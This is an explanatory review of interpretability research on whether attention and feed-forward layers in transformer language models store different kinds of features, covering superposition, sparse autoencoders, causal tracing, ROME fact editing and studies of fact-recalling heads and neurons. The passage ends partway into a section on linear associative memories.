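# Whether attention layers and feed-forward layers in language models store different kinds of features

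## What would it mean for attention and feed-forward layers to hold different features?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Most such models are transformers, a design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each containing an attention layer and a feed-forward layer (often called the MLP, for multilayer perceptron). The attention layer gathers information from different places in the text, while the feed-forward layer works on one place at a time. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have asked whether the two layers also differ in what they contain. One popular view is that feed-forward layers store facts about the world, while attention layers hold relations or the local context of a word.

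The claim that attention and feed-forward layers hold different features can mean several things. A layer might "hold" a fact in its weights, which stay the same for every text once training ends, or in the vector it outputs for a particular sentence. Two layers might also output the same content but obtain it in different ways. Distinguishing these cases requires some of the mathematics of the transformer.

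### Inside a transformer block

The model starts by turning each token into a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ runs from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Every layer then adds something to that vector. The running total at each token position is the residual stream. Write $x_i^{l}$ for the residual stream at position $i$ after block $l$. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the block as two additions:

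$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1})$$

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid},l})$$

Here $x_i^{\text{mid},l}$ is the vector after the block's attention layer and before its feed-forward layer. The equations omit a normalisation step that rescales each vector before a layer uses it. Omitting it does not affect anything below, because it works on one position at a time.

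Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and what a layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

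An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which run in parallel and whose outputs add up. Dropping the block number, one head computes

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O, \qquad a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

The query matrix $W_Q$ turns the vector at the current position $i$ into a query, and the key matrix $W_K$ turns the vector at each available position $j$ into a key. The dot product of the query and each key is a score for how well they match. The softmax function converts the scores into positive weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to one, and a head "attends" to a position when it gives that position a large weight. The value matrix $W_V$ compresses the vector at position $j$ to the head's width $d_h$, often 64 or 128 numbers, and the output matrix $W_O$ expands the result back to $d$ numbers.

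Queries and keys determine where a head gets information from, and the product $W_V W_O$, usually written $W_{OV}$, determines which information it moves and in what form. Because the head is much narrower than the residual stream, it passes on only part of the source vector. Arora (2022), in *Some intuitions about transformers*, points out that a head should therefore be able to copy particular features of a token without copying the rest.

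The feed-forward layer is simpler to write down:

$$\text{FFN}(x_i) = g(x_i W_{\text{in}})\, W_{\text{out}} = \sum_u n_u\, w_u$$

The input matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ produces a longer list of numbers, typically $4d$ of them. The function $g$, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, then acts on each number separately. The results $n_u$ are the neuron activations. Each neuron $u$ has its own output vector $w_u$, a row of $W_{\text{out}}$, and the layer adds up these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. Ferrando and colleagues explain that this can be read as a memory in which the columns of $W_{\text{in}}$ detect patterns and the rows of $W_{\text{out}}$ are what the memory returns when a pattern occurs. Much of the intuition that feed-forward layers store facts comes from this reading.

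The feed-forward equation contains only position $i$, while the attention equation sums over positions $j$. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) describes attention layers as "the only module that communicates information between positions". The design fixes this difference before any training and for any text, so it is not a discovery about what a model has learned. The work of feed-forward layers can still depend on context, because each one operates on whatever attention has already brought to its position.

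### One prompt, several routes

If each word in the prompt "The capital of France is" is one token, the vector at "is" initially contains nothing about France. A head at "is" compares its query with the keys of all five tokens and might give weights of 0.6 to "France", 0.3 to "capital" and 0.1 in total to the other three (these numbers are invented). It multiplies each of the five source vectors by $W_{OV}$ and adds the results in those proportions. The feed-forward layer at "is" then receives the mixture. The same block runs at the other positions at the same time. At "France", attention can draw on "The capital of" but not on "is", because heads can't use later positions.

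After the last block, the model multiplies the vector at "is" by a final matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A good model gives "Paris" the highest logit. The final vector is a sum, so if we ignore the final normalisation, each logit is also a sum, with one direct contribution from each head and each feed-forward layer.

The equations don't determine how the model reaches "Paris". Attention could carry "France" and "capital" to the last position, where a feed-forward neuron responds to the combination and adds "Paris". Or a feed-forward layer could add facts about France, including its capital, at the "France" position, and a later attention head could copy the capital to the last position. Geva and colleagues found evidence mostly for the second route in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, though attention heads often contributed facts of their own.

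Attention weights can also hold facts, because $W_{OV}$ is a learned matrix that training could shape to turn "France" directly into "Paris". Elhage and colleagues found something close to this in a one-layer model with no feed-forward layers. When "Israel" appeared earlier in the text and the current token was "K", the model raised the probability of "nes", as in Knesset, the Israeli parliament.

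### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as a word being plural, the text being legal prose, or the country in question being France. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, acknowledge that a satisfactory definition is hard to find and use a provisional one. Their central assumption is that features correspond to directions in the space of activations. If features 1 and 2 are present with strengths $s_1$ and $s_2$, the activation vector contains $s_1 v_1 + s_2 v_2$, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the features' directions. In a familiar example from word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

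The assumption has apparent exceptions. Researchers have found the months of the year arranged in a circle, which no single direction can represent. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that such circles can emerge when ordinary one-directional features are compressed, though it also reports signs of features that are not linear in the strict mathematical sense. Nearly everyone in the field still uses directions to compare layers.

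A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another. Models seem to need many more features than that. Superposition is the hypothesis that models represent the extra features by using directions that are almost at right angles. *Representational Capacity* (2026) notes that the number of such directions can grow exponentially with $d$. Because these directions overlap slightly, one active feature makes the vector look as if several others were slightly active too, an effect called interference. Interference is low when features are sparse, meaning each is rarely active, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together.

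Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in small artificial networks. They trained a network to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover them through a ReLU. When the features were always active, the network kept only the most important ones, one per dimension, and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, it stored more features than it had dimensions, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions and later in more complicated arrangements. They said it was unclear how far these results carried over to full-sized language models.

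### Sparse autoencoders

If features overlap like this, looking at individual neurons will not reveal them, since one neuron takes part in many features. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. In the version of Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, an encoder computes how active each feature is, and a decoder rebuilds the activation vector $x$ from the active ones:

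$$f_k(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_k, \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_k f_k(x)\, v_k$$

$W_e$ is the encoder's weight matrix, $b_d$ and $b_e$ are constant offsets, and $v_k$ is the decoder direction of feature $k$, a vector of length one. The full set of decoder directions is the dictionary. Training minimises a loss with two terms, which Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, write out as

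$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha \sum_k |f_k(x)|$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes feature activity so that the network reconstructs each vector from few features. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Fixing the length of the decoder directions prevents the network from lowering the second penalty by shrinking every $f_k$ and lengthening every $v_k$ to compensate. Dictionaries are usually larger than the layer they describe. Bricken and colleagues, for example, trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons.

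The results can be easy to interpret. One feature that Cunningham and colleagues found responds to apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowers the model's score for a following "s", as in "let's". Researchers can train a dictionary on the residual stream, feed-forward activations or attention activations, and the choice affects what the scores mean.

A dictionary is a noisy estimate of a model's features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes two dictionaries of 262,144 features each, trained on the output of the same feed-forward layer of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. They differed only in their random seed. By a fairly strict test (a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder vector), only 4.81% of the features in one reappeared in the other. A low match between an attention dictionary and a feed-forward dictionary is therefore hard to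 interpret unless we know how well two dictionaries of the same layer match.

Dictionaries can also miss features that a layer holds. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) argues that a layer can represent a feature as a direction even when a linear readout can't recover it. Sparse autoencoders rely on both the direction and the linear readout, so a feature's absence from a dictionary is weak evidence that the layer lacks it.

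### Three kinds of feature

A factual feature carries knowledge about an entity or a word that the model learned in training. When Geva and colleagues converted GPT-J's internal vector for "Joe Montana" into vocabulary scores, the top tokens included "NFL", "Football" and "quarterback". None of these was in the name, so they came from the model's weights.

The literature uses "relational" in two senses and does not always distinguish them. One sense refers to a knowledge relation, such as "capital of" or "created by". For the prompt "LGA 775 is created by" (an Intel processor socket), *InversionView* (2024) finds that some heads promote words that fit the subject, such as "chip" and "Intel", while others promote words that fit the relation, such as "Apple", "Nintendo" and "Intel".

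The other sense is a relation between positions in the text. The best-known case is induction, which means repeating the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", induction predicts "sat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traces the mechanism to two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head copies into each position a record of the token just before it, so the position of "sat" records that "cat" came before. At the second "cat", the later head attends to the position with that record and copies its token, "sat". The rule works even for random tokens that never occurred together in training, so it does not depend on stored facts.

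*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary feature that means "'board' is next by induction". It fires on "black" when "blackboard" has appeared earlier in the text.

A relation between positions needs attention, because a feed-forward layer can't compare two positions by itself. Finding induction features in attention layers is therefore partly a result of how transformers are built. A knowledge relation doesn't have to come from attention, since a feed-forward layer could write "capital of" at the word "capital" from that word alone. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) finds that feed-forward outputs promote the whole set of answers that fit a relation.

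A local-mixing feature depends on combining a token with its near neighbours. Kissane and colleagues found one in attention outputs that amounts to "I am in a question". This feature is active in the phrase "Which pass option" and raises the score of a question mark. The three kinds are a convenient scheme that leaves out a good deal, including features they found for the topic of a longer passage, such as a text about pets.

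### Four claims in one

The statement that attention and feed-forward layers hold different features can mean any of the following.

1. The storage claim: the weights of the two layer types store different information. Facts might sit in $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ and be absent from $W_{OV}$.
2. The content claim: the outputs contain different features. A good list of everything that attention outputs represent would have little in common with the list for feed-forward outputs.
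3. The subspace claim: the outputs occupy different subspaces. The two layer types would use separate sets of dimensions of the residual stream.
4. The computation claim: the layers perform different operations on what they receive. The architecture guarantees a minimal version of this, so the open part is what training adds to it.

Because of superposition, attention and feed-forward layers can write different features to the same subspace. In a two-dimensional residual stream, for example, attention could write features at 0 and 90 degrees while the feed-forward layer writes features at 45 and 135 degrees. All four features differ, but each layer's pair spans the whole plane. We would expect this kind of sharing by default in a model with thousands of features in a few thousand dimensions, so finding that the two layers' outputs overlap would not rule out that they hold different features.

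When an attention head copies a feature, some of the remaining claims can be true while others are false. Suppose an early feed-forward layer, at the position of "France", adds $4p$ to the residual stream, where $p$ is a unit vector that represents "Paris". Many blocks later, a head at "is" attends to "France" with weight 0.6, and its matrix $W_{OV}$ turns $p$ into $0.5p$. The head then adds $0.6 \times 4 \times 0.5\,p = 1.2p$ at "is". A dictionary trained on this attention layer's output may well contain a "Paris" feature with the same decoder direction as the feed-forward one. The storage claim is true here because the fact came from feed-forward weights, and the computation claim is true because the feed-forward layer produced the feature and the attention layer moved it. The content and subspace claims are false for this feature.

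If $W_{OV}$ instead turns $p$ into $0.5q$, with $q$ at right angles to $p$, the attention output carries the same fact in a new direction. The two features will then look unrelated to anyone who compares decoder directions. Comparing the tokens on which the features fire can also mislead, because even in the original case the feed-forward feature fires on "France" and the attention feature on "is", so they look different although their directions agree.

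Copying is common, at least in the simplest models. Elhage and colleagues judged that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model without feed-forward layers were "significantly copying", meaning that attention to a token mostly raised the probability of that same token. They tested this using the eigenvalues of the matrix that maps source tokens to output scores, where a positive eigenvalue marks a combination of tokens that raises its own score. They did not consider the test conclusive, because a matrix can pass it and still lower the scores of some tokens it is supposed to copy. In slightly larger models, they saw heads that carried over a blend of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which is copying in some sense, although no single token is copied. We can't learn how often heads copy feed-forward features from a model that has no feed-forward layers.

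A feed-forward layer can also read a feature that attention has just written and write it again, making it stronger or weaker. Some neurons appear to write the negative of what they read, which Elhage and colleagues interpret as a possible way of clearing space in the residual stream. Such a neuron writes along the same direction as an attention feature but removes that feature's content.

Examining individual features more closely resolves part of this problem. If the attention weights $a_{ij}$ are held fixed, a head's output is a linear function of the source vectors, and each source vector is a sum of earlier layers' outputs. Kissane and colleagues use this to divide an attention feature's activation among the positions and earlier components that fed it (they also hold the normalisation fixed). In the "Paris" example, this method would trace the activation back to the feed-forward layer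 at "France" but no further, because the output of the function $g$ inside that layer can't be divided among its inputs in the same way.

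## Are facts kept in feed-forward layers and relations in attention heads?

The view that feed-forward layers store facts goes back to 2020, when Geva, Schuster and colleagues proposed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that the parameters in these layers act as a memory. Until then, research on transformers had concentrated on attention, although feed-forward layers contain about two-thirds of a typical model's parameters ($8d^2$ per block, against $4d^2$ for attention). The idea that attention heads store relations comes more from later work on how a model retrieves the fact a prompt calls for.

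### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Leaving out constant offsets, Geva and colleagues wrote the layer as

$$\text{FF}(x) = f(xK^{\top})\,V$$

This is the same feed-forward equation as before, but they call the pattern detectors keys (the rows of $K$), the neurons' output vectors values (the rows of $V$), and the neuron activations coefficients. An earlier type of network called a neural memory is almost the same, but uses a softmax to make the coefficients sum to one. The resemblance follows from the algebra alone and would hold for a network with random weights, so it isn't evidence of what a trained model's memories contain.

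The researchers sampled ten keys from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each of the 160 keys, they computed its coefficient on every sentence prefix in the training text and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest values. Graduate students then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. Keys in layers 1 to 9 responded mostly to surface patterns, such as text ending in "substitutes". In layers 10 to 16, more of the keys responded to topics, such as television shows.

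The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues converted each value into scores over the vocabulary and checked whether its top token was the one that had followed the key's strongest trigger in the training text. In the first ten layers, the two almost never matched. In the upper layers, the agreement rate reached 3.5%, far above chance (0.0004%) but low. A layer's overall output was also hard to predict from individual memories. Hundreds were active at a time, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from that of every memory in the layer.

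This is good evidence that feed-forward neurons detect patterns in text and that some of them promote a likely next word, but not yet that they store facts about the world. One of the values that best matched their triggers promoted "part" after phrases like "owing in large", which is knowledge of English idiom. The key of another neuron, in layer 10, responded to sentences about membership of a group, such as "He was also a part of the Indian delegation". Membership is a relation, so the experiment that later papers cite as evidence that feed-forward layers store facts also found a relation there.

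Researchers still interpret single feed-forward neurons as memories. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, argues for the claim in its title. But the work that did most to establish the link between feed-forward layers and facts treated a layer's whole output matrix as one memory.

### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, represented a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is in downtown" and "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, uses three runs of the model per prompt. It is a form of activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another.

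1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record all its internal vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, and the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they use the same noisy input but put back one clean vector, at one position and layer, and let the model continue from there.

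The indirect effect of a vector $h$ is the amount of probability that restoring it returns to the correct object $o$:

$$\text{IE}(h) = P_{\text{corrupted, clean } h}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. The noise lowered the probability of the correct object by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only feed-forward outputs at that token had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

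In a further test, Meng and colleagues held the feed-forward outputs at the subject token at their corrupted values while restoring the residual stream. Restoring it in the lowest layers then did little to recover the correct answer, but restoring it in higher layers worked almost as well as before. Holding the attention outputs fixed did not have a comparable effect. The middle feed-forward layers therefore seem to make an essential change to the subject's vector, which is complete by the higher layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that these middle layers retrieve properties of the subject, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle feed-forward layers could store a given fact equally well.

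Tracing is about activations, though, and the storage claim is about weights. To test the weights they built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). With vectors written as columns, let $W$ be the matrix that turns neuron activations into the layer's output. ROME looks for a new matrix $\hat W$ that returns a chosen value $v_*$ for a chosen key $k_*$ and disturbs other stored pairs as little as possible. The solution is

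$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives $Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*) = v_*$, as required. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, represents which directions are common among keys, and using its inverse makes the change affect those directions less.

Meng and colleagues compute the key by averaging the layer's neuron activations at the end of the subject's name over a set of short random texts that end with that name. To find the value, they optimise an output vector to make the model predict the new object, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "[subject] is a". They then insert the key and value with the formula above.

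Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false facts, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After editing, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when the prompt was rephrased. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was still more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did about as well on the edited fact but dropped to 40.4% on the similar subjects. ROME's edits generalised best when made in the middle layers at the last subject token. This matched the earlier tracing results, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they had found where the facts were stored.

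### Does a successful edit show where a fact was?

ROME optimises a value vector to produce the new answer, so a successful edit shows that a feed-forward layer can hold such a fact, but not that it held the old one. The case that it did depended on the match between editing and tracing results. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this match for individual facts. If tracing places a fact around layer 17, then layer 17 should be a good place to rewrite it.

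Hase et al. (2023) used causal tracing to estimate where GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, stores 652 facts that it could complete correctly. They also measured how well the editing method ROME rewrote those facts at nine different layers. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, where researchers usually make such edits. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

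Hase and colleagues got similar results when they scored edits on paraphrases and on similar subjects, and when they used another dataset or GPT-2 XL. These checks matter because the first result could have been a ceiling effect. Edits had an average success score above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening facts and forcing the model to give the correct answer from a noisy subject, which is very close to what tracing does. Even then, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variance.

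Hase and colleagues argued that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing shows where the model's representations carry information about a fact while it processes a prompt, and editing shows where a change to the weights has the most effect. They suggested that many layers could store a fact, that some happen to do so, and that an edit elsewhere can override them. This is close to the conjecture of Meng and colleagues about the middle layers, although the edits also worked in layers well outside the middle. Another explanation, which *Summing Up the Facts* attributes to Thibodeau (2022), is that ROME may add a "loud" fact that drowns out the original.

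If these replies are correct, tracing still describes what happens inside the model, but the editing results are not evidence of where the model stored the original fact. The dispute also settled nothing about attention, because Hase and colleagues traced and edited only feed-forward layers. They chose those layers because of earlier evidence that facts were stored there.

### Attention heads that know capitals

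Because of this mismatch between tracing and editing, Geva and colleagues (2023) studied the whole process of factual recall in GPT-2 and GPT-J. They first stopped the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions across a range of neighbouring layers, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Blocking attention to the subject's positions in the middle and upper layers lowered it by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other positions, which carry the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. So information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject does.

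To see what the subject's vector contains by that point, they then converted it into vocabulary scores and measured what share of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. At the last subject token, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Removing the output of early feed-forward layers cut it by about 88% on average, while removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%. They call this process enrichment. The results broadly support the picture from causal tracing, though with the facts spread over more of the early layers. Some of the information is there from the start, since a subject's best-scoring token embedding already averaged 19.3% in GPT-2.

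For the last step, extraction, they checked whether the top token of any layer's output at the last position matched the model's final answer. At least one attention layer's top token matched for 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. When they blocked attention to the subject, the figure for attention layers fell to 30.2%.

When attention extracted an answer, the answer was usually not ready to copy from the subject's vector. It ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens that the vector promoted, out of a vocabulary of some 50,000, and the attention output moved it to first place. The head must therefore transform what it reads, which makes the storage claim less secure than if the head only copied. Because $W_{OV}$ is the same for every prompt, the pairing of countries with capitals must exist either in $W_{OV}$ itself or in the vectors, where feed-forward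 layers might have written the capital in a form that the head only translates.

Geva and colleagues tested the second possibility by multiplying $W_{OV}$ on both sides by the model's embedding matrix. The result scores every pair of tokens by how strongly the head promotes one when it attends to the other. The test uses the raw embedding of "France", before any feed-forward layer has added to it. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, they found a head that had the answer among its top ten tokens for the subject. In GPT-2 these pairings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the model, and the most frequent heads each held hundreds of pairings.

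The test is approximate, because in a real prompt a head reads an enriched vector rather than a raw embedding. Enrichment clearly matters too, because extraction fell by up to half when Geva and colleagues gave the attention layers the subject's vector from an early layer. Both layer types seem to contribute factual knowledge to the same answer. The test's result contradicts the strong form of the storage claim, which holds that attention weights contain no facts.

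The contribution of attention layers may also depend on the model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) intervened on both layer types across several architectures. In GPT-type models, early feed-forward layers again played a key part in storing facts. In models based on Alibaba's Qwen, factual associations were more concentrated in attention than in feed-forward layers. Most of the evidence for the standard picture comes from GPT-2 and GPT-J, so part of that picture may be specific to those models.

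### Recall as a sum

*Summing Up the Facts* finds that Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, recalls facts by combining several components rather than by using the relation to look up the one correct attribute. Each component raises the scores of a range of plausible answers, and the correct answer wins because all of them raise its score.

An attention head's output is a sum over token positions, so its direct contribution to the correct answer's logit can be split into a part from the subject's tokens and a part from the relation's tokens. For a given relation, a head counts as a subject head if the subject's part is on average more than ten times the relation's, a relation head if the reverse is true, and a mixed head otherwise.

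Subject heads extract attributes of the subject whether or not the prompt asks for them. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still promotes "basketball". Some are very narrow, including one that extracts basketball and no other sport. Relation heads attend to words such as "has the capital city" and promote many cities, in similar proportions whatever the country. Replacing their outputs with those from prompts about other subjects did not reduce performance on average, so relation heads can't be carrying the specific fact. Mixed heads do both. Even the part of their output that comes from the relation's tokens often favours the correct answer, apparently because information about the subject has already spread to those tokens.

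The feed-forward layers at the last position behave like relation heads and don't favour the correct answer either.

Suppose that, for the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", subject heads add 2 to the logits of both "Italy" and "Rome", while relation heads and feed-forward layers together add 1.5 to "Italy", "Spain" and every other country (the numbers are invented). "Italy" then gets 3.5, "Rome" 2 and "Spain" 1.5, so "Italy" leads only because it receives both contributions.

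*Summing Up the Facts* reports that at the last position, where the model answers, some attention heads supply facts about the subject, and feed-forward layers supply answers that fit the relation. This fits badly with the idea that feed-forward layers hold facts and attention heads hold relations. It does not overturn the evidence that earlier feed-forward layers enrich the subject's vectors, because the paper examines feed-forward layers only at the last position, and the subject heads read from those enriched vectors. The dataset was also small and written by hand, and there are early signs that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject.

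### Where are the knowledge relations?

A knowledge relation such as "capital of" can be present in a model in two ways, because the model has to recognize that a prompt asks for a capital and also has to map the country to its capital. Studies of attention heads have mostly looked at the mapping, while studies of neurons have mostly looked at how the model recognizes the relation.

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, turned the weight test from the work on recall into a survey of whole models. For each head they computed

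$$M = E\,W_{OV}\,U$$

where $E$ is the embedding matrix and $U$ is the final matrix that produces logits. Row $s$ of $M$ shows how strongly the head promotes each token when it reads token $s$. For a relation with a list $D$ of known pairs, such as France and Paris, the head's score is the share of pairs whose second member is among the $k$ highest entries in the row of the first:

$$\phi = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,t \in \text{top}_k(M_s)\,\big]$$

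They set $k$ to 10 for most relations and models, and counted a head as implementing a relation if it scored at least 15%. Across six models and 20 relations, including linguistic ones such as verb to past tense, they found such heads mainly in the middle and upper layers. Many heads implemented several relations, and a single relation was usually spread over many heads to different degrees. In Llama-3.1 8B, the heads' scores for "country to capital" correlated at 0.85 with what the heads promoted on real text. For "work to location", the correlation was only about 0.45.

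They also removed the country-to-capital heads from Pythia 12B by setting their outputs to zero. The model's accuracy at naming capitals fell from 97% to 0%, while removing the same number of random heads left it at 95%. Accuracy on control tasks with other relations stayed at about 90%, so the removal had not just broken the model. However, the procedure could remove up to 150 heads, and the drops in Llama-3.1 were often smaller.

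The evidence that the heads store capitals comes from $M$, which involves no feed-forward weights. Removing the heads would do the same damage if they only read out what feed-forward layers had stored, so the removal alone would not show storage. Even $M$ leaves some doubt, because the raw embeddings of "France" and "Paris" may already have something in common that a head could pass on.

*Linear relation decoding* is a different approach, which tests how simply a model's answer can be computed from the subject's vector. For each relation, *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) approximates everything the model does between the two with one linear map and a constant offset. For most relations, the approximation predicts the model's answers well above chance. The method doesn't identify which component is responsible, but a head with fixed attention weights is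 a linear map, and *Summing Up the Facts* reports such maps in the $W_{OV}$ matrices of heads. Linear approximations work poorly for some relations, such as company CEOs, where no linear method agreed with GPT-J more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J could name the CEOs of 69 companies. GPT-J must compute those answers non-linearly, which a single head's $W_{OV}$ can't do.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, found neurons specific to relations in feed-forward layers. They tested 12 knowledge relations in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama-2. For each relation, they ranked neurons by how well their activity distinguished prompts about that relation from prompts about the others, and kept the top 3,000, about 0.4% of the feed-forward neurons in the smaller model. Most were in the middle layers. Setting these neurons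 to zero clearly lowered accuracy for most relations, even on subjects not used to choose the neurons, while zeroing 3,000 random neurons changed little.

Because the test subjects were new, the effect can't come from neurons for individual entities. It might still come partly from neurons that respond to the wording of the prompts, since the test prompts used the same templates. However, some of the neurons also worked in other languages. Different relations shared neurons. "Father" and "mother" had 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons in common, and zeroing the neurons for one relation sometimes improved answers about another.

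*Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) also places relations in feed-forward weights. It traces the relation instead of the subject, picks the fifth feed-forward layer and edits the relation there with ROME. Hase and colleagues' objection applies here too, because the edit could work even if the relation was not stored in that layer.

Neither study compared attention heads and feed-forward neurons on the same relation in the same model, so the results don't favor one over the other. Elhelo and Geva examined only heads, while Liu and colleagues searched only neurons, citing earlier studies that had found most knowledge there. Each group found relations where it looked. The findings are also compatible, since neurons could register which relation a prompt involves while heads carry out the mapping. The results do rule out the simple view that feed-forward layers have no part in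 knowledge relations.

### Heads and neurons that prefer recall

In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) measured both layer types in one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but they compared recall with reasoning rather than facts with relations. They used 30 questions that call for a stored fact, such as the capital of France, and 30 that call for reasoning. The reasoning set drew on linguistics puzzles, in which the solver works out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences. They recorded activity at the last token of each prompt and tested which components responded differently to the two kinds of task.

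In the model, 74% of attention heads specialised consistently: 239 in recall, 219 in reasoning and 125 mixed. About a third of the feed-forward neurons also passed a strict selectivity test, with clusters around layer 4 for recall and layer 22 for reasoning. Disabling the recall components lowered recall accuracy by 15% and reasoning accuracy by 2%. Disabling the reasoning components lowered reasoning accuracy by 14% and recall accuracy by 3%. Disabling the same number of random components lowered each by about 2%.

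Each task had only 30 questions, so a drop of 15% amounts to four or five questions if the interventions used the same set. Fartale and colleagues state in their abstract that the pattern holds across Qwen, LLaMA-3 and Mistral, but their methods cover only one Qwen model, and they list LLaMA and Mistral as future work in their conclusion. They also describe early layers as specialised for recall and late layers for reasoning, but their cross-validated list puts layers 1, 2 and 18 under reasoning and layers 19 and 25 under recall.

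Even at face value, the counts don't support a division of content between the layer types, because both contain many components that prefer each task. More importantly, a component can be selective for a recall task without storing the facts being recalled. The recall-preferring heads tended to attend narrowly to the names of entities, and a head like that will be active whenever a question is about a named country. If it only copies what a feed-forward layer has written, it will still pass the selectivity test, and removing it will damage recall, even though its weights store no capital cities. To show that a component stores facts, researchers have to examine its weights, as Elhelo and Geva did for heads, or train models in which they control what each layer type can learn.

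## What can each layer type store in principle, and what does training put there?

Researchers who train a small model from scratch know every fact in its training data, and they can shrink a layer or leave it out. This lets them study how much each layer type can store and, separately, what training puts there. The two may differ, because a layer that could hold a fact may never learn it if another layer learns it first.

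### A memory made of outer products

Most of the theory treats a weight matrix as a linear associative memory, an idea that dates from the 1970s. Each fact is a pair of vectors, a key $k_i$ for the subject and a value $v_i$ for the answer. (These are not the keys and values that attention computes.) The outer product $v_i k_i^{\top}$ is a matrix containing every entry of $v_i$ multiplied by every entry of $k_i$. The memory is the sum of these matrices:

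$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}, \qquad Wq = \sum_i (k_i \cdot q)\, v_i$$

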